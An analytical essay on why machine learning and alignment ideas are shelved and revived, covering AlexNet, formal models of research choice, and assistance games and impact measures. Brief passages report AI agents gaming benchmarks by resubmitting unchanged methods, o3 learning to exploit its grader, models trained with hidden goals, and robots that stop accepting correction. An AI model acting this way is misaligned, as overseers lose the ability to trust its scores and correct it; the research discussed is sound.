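Neural networks had some successes in the same years. Understanding AI reports that LeCun's networks at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. In 2009 LSTM networks won several contests in reading connected handwriting, and Geoffrey Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on GPUs that worked better than Hinton had expected. But attempts to apply networks to larger and more complex images had gone badly, and nobody could tell whether the method was at fault or the networks and data sets were too small.

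A few groups kept the work going. Banks used neural networks commercially to read cheques, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme under Hinton. Hinton also attracted young researchers to Toronto, including LeCun, who spent a year there in the 1980s, and Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who were students there when they built the network that changed most people's minds about the field.

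Neural networks needed a large collection of labelled images, and most experts doubted that one was worth making. When Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." Li recalls that people at the time "did not believe in data". The doubts were partly practical, since she and a student calculated that labelling the images with student helpers would take more than 18 years, which online workers later reduced to two.

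*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contests of 2010 or 2011, so those contests did not test the neglected method. They did show that the favoured methods gained little from more data. The 2010 winner, which combined sparse coding with support vector machines, was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on it. These results seemed to prove the doubters right, and Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet.

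### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet entry by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, had much the same design as LeCun's networks of the 1990s. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Its designers trained it on 1.2 million images using two GPUs. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) lists the changes in training, which included a simpler non-linear function that sped up learning, dropout, and altered copies of the training images.

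*ZynqNet* (2020) reports that AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many accounts give 16.4%, the result without training images from outside the contest. By 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks, and by 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

The size of the network, the data and the training method all changed at once, so the contest result cannot show how much each contributed. AlexNet probably could not have come much earlier, because Nvidia released CUDA, its software for running general computations on graphics chips, in 2006, and ImageNet appeared in 2009.

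### Three claims about reasonable shelving

"It was reasonable to shelve neural networks" can mean three things, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

1. Using another method was reasonable. This requires only that the other method worked better on the tasks and machines of the day.
2. Reducing the work was reasonable. This requires an obstacle that more people were unlikely to overcome soon.
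3. Stopping nearly all of the work was reasonable. This requires good evidence that the obstacle was permanent, because a few small groups cost little and can notice when conditions change.

In the late 1960s the critics were right that single-layer perceptrons could not solve problems that ordinary programs solved easily, and that three capable groups had failed to train deeper networks. Their third claim was wrong, though not by much. The proofs did not cover deeper networks, and Minsky and Papert themselves had called for more research on them, but nobody could yet point to a deep network that had learned something useful.

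Around 2000 the first claim was clearly true for anyone with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer. The second was also reasonable until cheap graphics chips and the speech results of 2009 weakened it. The third was much harder to defend than it had been in 1969, because deep networks were already reading cheques and no theorem ruled out larger ones. Many critics treated the lack of guarantees as if it were evidence of failure.

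None of these verdicts depends on AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Treating a guess about deep networks as a proof would have been a mistake even if AlexNet had lost.

The same test gives mixed results for the five revived methods, judged by what researchers knew at the time.

| Method and period | Using another method | Reducing the work | Stopping nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
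| Mixtures of experts, 1990s to mid-2010s | Reasonable: running every expert saved no computation | Reasonable: trials had shown no large gains | Not reasonable: nobody had tried running a few experts on very large data sets |
| Recurrent networks, after 2017 | Reasonable: transformers trained faster | Reasonable: most texts were short enough for attention | Not reasonable: attention's cost on long texts was obvious, and a fast recurrent layer was in print by 2018 |
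| Diffusion models, 2015 to 2019 | Reasonable: early samples were blurry and slow to make | Hardly applies: there was little work to reduce | Not reasonable: the method scored well on likelihood, and its code was public |
| Sparse coding, 2010s | Reasonable: simpler encoders did as well, and deep networks did better | Reasonable, for the same reason | Reasonable for image recognition, but not for signal processing, where it was still useful |
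| Preference-based reinforcement learning, before 2017 | Reasonable: games came with a built-in score | Not reasonable: small trials were succeeding | Not reasonable: it had never failed a serious test |

Stopping work was justified only for sparse coding, and only for one use. Researchers had compared it directly with simpler methods on the same task and understood why those did as well. In 2012, they could not have considered its later use in interpreting language models. The 2022 scaling law for mixtures of experts was weaker evidence, because it relied on a long extrapolation.

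## Formal models of when to drop a method and when to return

The three-part test of reasonable shelving depends on what further work would have required and what it might have achieved. Economists and philosophers of science have modeled this choice quantitatively, for single researchers and for whole fields.

### One researcher and a closed box

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a set of closed boxes. Each holds an unknown reward and costs a known amount to open. The searcher can open any number, in any order, but keeps only the best reward. A laboratory that can test several methods for a task but needs only one is in a similar position.

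Suppose the current method is worth 50, and an untried one has a 5% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. Success would bring a gain of 50, so the expected gain from a test is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The laboratory should test the new method if the test costs 1, but not if it costs 4.

For many boxes, Weitzman gave each a reservation price, the value that the searcher's best reward so far must have for opening the box to just break even. For a box that holds R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and costs c to open, the reservation price is

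z = R − c/p

The untried method has a reservation price of 100 − 4/0.05 = 20 at the higher cost and 100 − 1/0.05 = 80 at the lower one. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found is above the reservation price of every closed box. A laboratory whose current method is worth 50 should therefore test the new one at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

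Researchers can thus be right to shelve the method when its cost is 4 and to revive it when its cost is 1, even though everyone puts its chance of success at 5% throughout. Changes in the other quantities can also justify a revival. The numbers in the table are invented, but the five histories and the retraining experiments include changes of each kind.

| Change from the first case | Value of the test | Cost of the test | Similar change in practice |
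|---|---|---|---|
| The test becomes cheaper | 2.5 | 1 | Karpathy could try an idea in minutes that would have taken days in 1989 |
| The payoff rises to 200 | 7.5 | 4 | Large language models gave sparse coding a new use |
| The chance of success rises to 10% | 5 | 4 | Pretrained language models gave preference training a better starting point |
| The present method is worth only 10 on a new task | 4.5 | 4 | Attention needs a great deal of computation on very long texts |

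Only the third change involves a new opinion about whether the method will work.

The rule can also favour long shots. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After allowing for interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega, because the company can stop if omega succeeds and try alpha if it fails. This plan is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha. The advantage disappears if the company can afford only one project, so long shots suit an established laboratory better than a doctoral student with time for a single project.

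Opening a box in this model reveals what it contains, but a small machine learning experiment can miss a good method. If a test detects a good method only half the time, the first test is worth 1.25 instead of 2.5. If that test fails, the chance that the method is good drops from 5% to 2.6%, and a second test is worth 0.64. A laboratory that pays 1 per test should test once, stop, and return if the cost of a test falls below 0.64.

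### Working on an idea without accepting it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) explains that acceptance depends on whether the evidence entitles us to assert an idea, while pursuit depends on whether the idea deserves further work. Accepting a machine learning method means using it as the best one available.

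A method's failure today settles only whether to accept it. Nobody should replace a method worth 50 with one that is worth nothing today. To decide whether to pursue the method, the laboratory has to compare the value of a test with its cost. The 5% estimate of the method's chance of success already accounts for its present failure. A researcher can consistently expect the method to fail and still spend 1 to test it.

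Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* why this distinction is necessary. New theories have had less testing than established ones, so if scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept, no new theory could catch up. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred system was incomplete when he began to promote it. He was betting that further work on it would achieve more than further repairs to the earth-centred one.

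The distinction does not determine which ideas to pursue. Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue a line of research progressing faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) criticised this proposal in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Laudan's proposal does not help with shelved methods, which make little progress because hardly anyone works on them.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, doubted that the distinction could justify a lone researcher pursuing the weaker of two theories. He argued that someone who wants true beliefs should develop the better-supported theory, because work on a false one tends to produce more falsehoods. This objection is weaker for methods, because a laboratory that tests a method and sees it fail can go back to its old one, losing only the resources it put into the test.

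### Dividing a field between two methods

Kitcher thought that pursuing an unlikely idea made more sense for someone who belongs to a community. In his model, N researchers choose between two methods, and the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the highest chance of success the method can reach, and k sets how quickly adding people raises the chance toward p. The first person adds the most. Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

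Suppose p is 60% for the likely method and 5% for the unlikely one, and k is 0.3 for both.

| Researchers on the likely method | Researchers on the unlikely method | Community's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 57.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 90 | 10 | 64.8% |
| 54 | 46 | 65.0% |

A field of nine or fewer researchers should put everyone on the method more likely to succeed, and a field of ten gains very little by splitting. With 100 researchers, the best split puts 46 on the less likely method, but the first ten of them provide nearly all of the benefit. A large field can therefore sustain an unpopular method with a small minority of its researchers.

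If all 100 researchers choose the more promising method, nobody works on the other. Kitcher found that personal ambition can lead to a better split. Suppose every researcher wants a prize for the discovery, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it. With these numbers, 94 people end up on the more promising method and 6 on the less promising one. Each of the 6 has a 0.70% chance of the prize, and each of the 94 has a 0.64% chance. A seventh person on the less promising method would have only a 0.63% chance, so nobody wants to switch. The community's chance of success is 64.2%, close to the best possible.

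This works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher's second formula for a method's chance of success is p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of people working on it divided by the number needed to reach its full chance of success, p. Suppose a neglected method needs 20 people to reach a 30% chance of success, and all 100 researchers work on a rival with a 60% chance. Each researcher has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who switches alone has a 0.2% chance, but if ten switch together, each has a 1.5% chance. Kitcher concluded that laboratory heads who can take their staff with them make a field more flexible.

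### When everyone sees the same early results

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each method is. In Kevin Zollman's models (2007, 2010), they have to learn this from results, and sharing those results widely can mislead them all. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests how far this finding holds by rerunning the simulations.

In a typical case, ten researchers choose between an old method that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, without knowing which is better. In each round, every researcher makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently prefer, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts.

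Even if all ten researchers tried the new method, their combined success rate in that round would fall below 50% about 42% of the time. When every researcher sees all the results, the whole group can return to the old method after an unlucky start, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. If the researchers form a ring and share results only with their two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly and someone is more likely to keep testing the new method. In Zollman's simulations, rings took longer to agree than groups that shared everything, but they were right more often.

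A research group needs what Zollman called transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for a method to get a fair trial and then ends. Stubborn researchers can also provide it, but a group whose members are both stubborn and isolated may never agree.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited sharing helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, little data per round and methods of nearly equal quality. The benefit disappeared once the new method succeeded 52.5% of the time. If ten researchers all tried such a method, their combined success rate would fall below 50% in fewer than one in a million rounds. In groups of 100, with the original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring led to the right answer in 100% of runs but took 1,977 rounds on average.

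They also pointed out that withholding data is an odd way to address a shortage of it. Researchers who keep testing both methods, or who demand more evidence before dropping one, avoid the same mistake without losing information. Transient diversity was still needed in all the models they discussed.

Researchers have since looked for other sources of diversity and questioned its importance. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own can outperform groups whose members always copy the best solution they know. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-Choice, Transient Diversity and the Efficiency of Scientific Inquiry*, ask what produces transient diversity and whether it determines how efficient research is.

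The best-known historical example of Zollman's effect has also become doubtful. Bacteria are the main cause of stomach ulcers, but for decades most doctors blamed acid and other factors. In the usual account, they dropped the bacterial explanation because of a 1954 study in which Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs. His method was unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes ulcers.

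*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports a search of 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, so most researchers had apparently dropped the idea before Palmer's study. By then, other scientists had failed to reproduce early bacterial experiments, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues add that wide sharing also exposes a mistaken study to more critics, and that other historical examples of the effect may be hard to find.

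The 1969 book *Perceptrons* is a similar case, since two leading groups had already given up on neural networks before it appeared. People can easily mistake a famous negative result for the cause of a decline that had already begun.

### Falling costs, lost skills and careers

In Weitzman's model, the boxes have fixed contents and known costs. He acknowledged that it leaves out uncertain costs and new opportunities that appear at random. When costs are falling, waiting can be better than testing now. If a test worth 2.5 costs 2 this year and will cost 1 next year, the net gain is 0.5 now and 1.5 later. But nobody knew in the 1990s when graphics chips would become useful for neural networks. When costs are unpredictable, someone has to keep checking whether they have fallen, and researchers who remember that a method failed but not what the test cost may never check again.

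Skills also decay when nobody practises a method for years. A test that takes 1 unit of resources may then need another 2 for relearning, which brings the total above the test's value of 2.5. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, discusses the practical difficulty of moving scientists from one method to another and stresses the need for training. In machine learning, other researchers had trouble reproducing neural Turing machines without the inventors' code. By contrast, people who had worked on preference-based learning in 2017 helped apply it to language models.

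Career incentives can work against the useful effect of ambition in Kitcher's model. Fischer notes that rushing into print can make sense for a scientist's career without serving science. A laboratory that tests 20 independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of at least one success. A student who tests one of them has a 95% chance of failure and may need a publication before the next job. The field may therefore need someone to test ideas that no student should take on unless a funder or laboratory rewards good attempts that fail.

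### How well the predictions fit the histories

The histories partly support Weitzman's rule. Very long texts made recurrent layers more attractive, and language models made preference training more useful, as the rule predicts. But a fall in costs did not bring every method back promptly. Small diffusion models needed little computing power by the standards of 2017, yet they did not produce competitive images until 2020. Researchers also had to redesign diffusion models to achieve this, and mixtures of experts to revive them, whereas the contents of Weitzman's boxes do not change.

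Kitcher's claim that a small minority can be enough has better support. Groups that built on the work of a few predecessors revived both mixtures of experts and preference-based learning. Three people wrote the 2020 diffusion paper and three built AlexNet, so the decisive step did not always need a critical mass, though the largest mixtures of experts did need the resources of big companies. Survivorship bias applies here too, since all of these examples are successes.

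None of the five histories is a clear case of Zollman's effect. The closest is the retreat from sparse autoencoders in 2025, when negative results spread quickly and Google DeepMind reduced its work on the method. But simpler methods had won some of the tests by wide margins, and widely shared results are least likely to mislead a field when the differences between methods are large. Anthropic also kept using sparse autoencoders, so the field stayed diverse.

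## Where alignment ideas differ from machine learning methods

Preference-based reinforcement learning is an alignment idea as well as a machine learning method. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that revived it, later led OpenAI's alignment team. Its history therefore applies directly to alignment, but the method had advantages that many alignment ideas lack. Anyone could see whether a simulated robot had done a backflip, and companies soon needed the method for a product.

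### Scores, arguments, scale, time and demand

When Ho and colleagues improved diffusion models, other researchers could look at the images and check their FID, a standard measure of image quality. Many alignment ideas have no comparable score. One open problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its ordinary answers are false. Researchers can test a method on questions they can answer themselves, but a method that reports what the model knows can get the same score on those questions as one that reports what a person would believe, because the two differ only on questions people cannot check. Weitzman's rule for choosing which options to investigate assumes that investigating an option reveals its value, but researchers could test one of these methods and still not know whether it works.

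Alignment ideas often lose support because of an argument rather than a failed test, whereas most researchers moved on from capsule networks after seeing how they performed. One example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute pioneered it and later became very pessimistic about solving alignment. According to one researcher the institute had supported, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed.

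In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner used the history of machine learning to argue against Christiano's later work, which tries to explain networks mathematically. He doubted it because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". The five histories only partly support this claim. Diffusion started from a result in physics, and Schlag and colleagues improved linear attention after proving what it was equivalent to.

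A method that failed a test in 1995 can succeed on faster chips, but faster chips can't fix an alignment idea that rests on a contradiction. An idea may deserve another look, even if nobody has improved it, if the argument against it assumed something false about future AI systems. Anyone who wants to revive such an idea should check whether the premise behind that argument still holds. The proofs in *Perceptrons* were sound, but its guess about deeper networks was wrong.

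Success on a weak system is also less reassuring in alignment. If a recurrent layer works in a small model but performs poorly in a large one, the laboratory loses a training run. A safety method may stop working because the model has become more capable, for instance by learning what its graders reward. Højmark and colleagues saw o3 become more sensitive to its grader during training, and someone who studied only an early version would have missed the problem. A company that relied on a faulty safety method for a very capable system might also be unable to go back to its old method.

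Alignment ideas may also have little time to mature. Mixtures of experts took 26 years to return and diffusion took five. If the systems that need a safety method arrive in five years, an idea that needs 20 years of work will come too late. A deadline favours ideas that are nearly ready, and supporters of less developed ideas cannot simply wait for an enabling condition to appear, as it did for preference learning.

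Commercial demand drove most of the revivals, but it supports only part of alignment research. In its 2025 survey of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting models by optimising their outputs. Most of the industry pays for this work because customers notice when a chatbot ignores instructions. Few customers would pay for a theory of how a system could rewrite itself and keep its goals. Neglect is therefore weaker evidence against such a theory than against a method for making better pictures, which companies had a strong commercial reason to pursue. But companies are also less likely to revive the theory. Some researchers try to get around this by looking for overlooked ideas that make models both safer and more capable.

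### Cheaper tests on today's models

These differences may matter less than they did ten years ago, because researchers can now test proposals about systems that once didn't exist. For example, language models can argue well enough to test a plan in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge. Researchers also build "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and score methods on whether they find or remove it. This partly makes up for the missing score, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

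Tests also require fewer resources than before where a benchmark already exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. A trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

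Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The cost difference is harder to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips, which is less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

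By Weitzman's rule, more long shots are worth trying when ideas are easier to test. But the agents tried few on their own. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature. They then ran two agents with a judge model that rejected proposals it rated as not novel enough. The resulting methods did as well or better on the scores the agents were optimising. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and a novel idea is different from a neglected old one. But the same set-up could start from a shelved idea, just as 30 of the runs started from a human one.

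The approach works only for faults that a benchmark can measure, because the agents need a score to optimise. A half-hour trial cannot reveal a fault that appears only after days of work. Agents can also cheat on a good benchmark. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. The evidence on stronger models is also limited. In one early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

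### How well anyone can judge an untested idea

Researchers have to rely on judgement where no test exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

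Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The discussions did not raise overall agreement, but it reached 68% when the first researcher reported strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from strongly confident judgements in which the two scores were at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of the labels. This estimate applies to pairs where one expert saw a clear difference, and agreement on ordinary pairs is much lower.

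The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and none of the 18 others was clearly better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so small differences between models mean little. Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

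The labels record experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose experiments, notes that people's judgements of an idea can change once someone has tried it. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before discussing them. About 23% of their disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but not the ones about value.

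*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence against the view that research communities overlook good ideas. It compared papers from 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, which six models wrote using the literature up to 2025. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper, which suggests that these ideas were weak rather than missed opportunities. But reviewers may also mark an idea down because it is unfamiliar. And a benchmark that rewards agreement with the following year's papers would have penalised a 2016 proposal to work on diffusion models.

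The agents that Chen and colleagues studied did well on a task where they could see how each method scored. AI may therefore help more with retesting shelved ideas than with choosing which ones to retest. People still make that choice. *rTaste* reports that an assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories found no evidence that any of the laboratories let agents set research agendas.

### What the field works on

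The 2025 survey by Arb Research sorts a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas. The table shows how many papers and posts the survey lists for some of these agendas.

| Agenda | Outputs listed, December 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attacking models to expose their faults | 57 |
| Sparse coding | 44 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 33 |
| Control: getting useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 22 |
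| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Assistance games | 5 |
| Mild optimisation: systems that aim for good enough instead of the maximum | 4 |

These counts are a rough guide to activity and don't measure quality. Sparse coding ranks second in the table for the year in which Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The survey mostly covers problems that are easy to write a paper about, as its compilers admit. Its total rose from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800, but they estimate that the field grows by only 20% a year. At that rate 300 would have become 360, so most of the increase came from a more thorough search. Still, the agendas at the bottom of the table are small, though none has disappeared.

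In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) offers an explanation for this kind of pattern. He compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Suppose Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results and gets another grant. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it matters for human survival. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems. Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to turn away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to approach it, and he would rather recruit people with the technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate.

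Wentworth assumes that most alignment work is of this kind and gives no figures on who leaves which problem. Wentworth also acknowledges that the same selection would occur if the easy problems were the right ones. The pattern of activity therefore cannot show that the field has chosen badly.

Several researchers disagreed in the discussions that followed. One pointed out that neural networks had made progress on language even though critics had long dismissed them as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem. This researcher argued that most work in a field can be useless while a few people do what matters. Wentworth answered that in alignment the most popular work was the useless part. The first researcher replied that popularity had been a poor guide in machine learning too, since few people noticed the first scaling laws for language models. That is a fair point about popularity,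 but language models eventually succeeded on tests that nearly everyone accepted, and alignment may not get such a test in time.

Another reply was that nobody has proved that debate or eliciting latent knowledge can't work, so it would be premature to give up on them at the first obstacle. A third researcher thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, and doubted that Wentworth could persuade them otherwise.

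The survey only partly fits the selection story. Attacking current models gives quick results and ranks first in the table, as Wentworth would expect. But debate, the essay's example of an easy problem that keeps attracting grants, had six outputs the following year, compared with nine for extracting latent knowledge.

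## Four out-of-favour alignment ideas and what has changed for each

Some neglected alignment ideas came with a definite mechanism, so anyone can check whether the obstacle that stopped them is still there. Six questions are enough for a first judgement:

1. What did the idea claim?
2. Why did interest fall?
3. Which obstacle was decisive?
4. Has that obstacle gone?
5. What is the cheapest informative test?
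6. What result would count against the idea?

Without an answer to the last question, supporters can explain every failure by saying that the right conditions have not arrived yet.

Assistance games, impact measures, iterated amplification and agent foundations are all little studied, but none has been abandoned. The 2025 survey of the field lists only a few outputs on assistance games and agent foundations, and it has no separate heading for the other two. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls assistance games "poorly studied" and says researchers had largely dismissed them for complex settings. New papers on assistance games and impact measures appeared in 2026. Iterated amplification is the least neglected of the four because researchers still study its central step, splitting a task among copies of a model, though few work on the training loop around that step.

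### Assistance games

In preference training, a person judges the assistant's behaviour from outside the task. In an assistance game, the person is a player. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a human H and a robot R as

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible goals, P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A goal θ is drawn at random, and only the human sees it. Both players then act at every step and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of these rewards, so the robot benefits from learning what the human wants.

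In one example, a person makes two items, then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ set at 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as a sign of a strong preference would add 90 more, for a total of 47.84. But if the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. By giving up 0.04 on the first two items, the person teaches the robot enough to raise the total by more than 3. Older methods assumed that people act as if no robot were learning from them, so they left out this kind of teaching.

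Good strategies for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning were very hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the game reduces to a planning problem for one player who does not know the human's goal, θ, but that planner has to choose a human action for every possible goal at once. With 5 actions and 20 goals, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor, yet published experiments still had fewer than 20 possible goals. The robot also needs a realistic model of how people act. Meanwhile, preference training worked on language models without a solution to the planning problem or a realistic model of human behaviour.

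Laidlaw and colleagues tried a far larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, in a world like the video game Minecraft's. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans and over 20,000 possible actions. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm built at most 7% of the house, even with adjustments to help it. It had to use the same noisy reward to learn both how to guess the plan and how to act on its guess, and it mostly learned that placing blocks was risky.

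AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One part of its network predicts the plan, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses both predictions to choose a move. To model the builder, the researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people and combined imitation of these recordings with search. The table shows results with this simulated builder.

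| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Human participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When a participant broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others like it.

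The decisive obstacle is therefore gone for at least one large game, but not in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the assistance game that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. That limit applies to the worst case, and an assistant can do much better on ordinary tasks.

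The evidence has two larger gaps. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full preference training, because people can hardly judge a single move such as a step to the left. Their assistant also practised on houses similar to those in the test. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a robot's willingness to accept correction in these games depends on a correct description of the rewards people might have, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli note in *Conservative Agency* (2019). If the true goal is missing from Θ, the robot may become confident in a wrong one and stop accepting correction.

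Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version of assistance games for language models that would be inexpensive to test. The hidden goal is a set of tests that a program must pass, a second language model plays a user who describes the task incompletely, and the assistant earns its reward only at the end of the conversation. Researchers could train one small model this way and another on preferences between whole conversations, using the same amount of compute, then try both on real users. It would count against assistance games if the first model did not ask better questions and pass more hidden tests, or if its advantage disappeared once real people replaced the simulated user or once users wanted something outside the training goals.

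### Impact measures

Assistance games aim to find the right goal, whereas impact measures aim to limit the damage from a wrong one. Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one that the designers should have specified. In the method of Turner and colleagues, called attainable utility preservation, the designers therefore give the agent some auxiliary goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

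PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one small grid world, a crate stands between the agent and the exit. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where it stays for good. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 10, 2 and 3 once the crate is stuck. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 0 + 6 + 3 = 9, and the scale is the sum of the do-nothing values, 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. With λ = 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the agent loses 0.67 × 9/24 = 0.25 of its reward of 1 for reaching the exit. If a longer route changes the three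 values by only 1 in total, the agent loses only 0.03, plus about 0.4% of the final reward for each extra step, so it takes the longer route.

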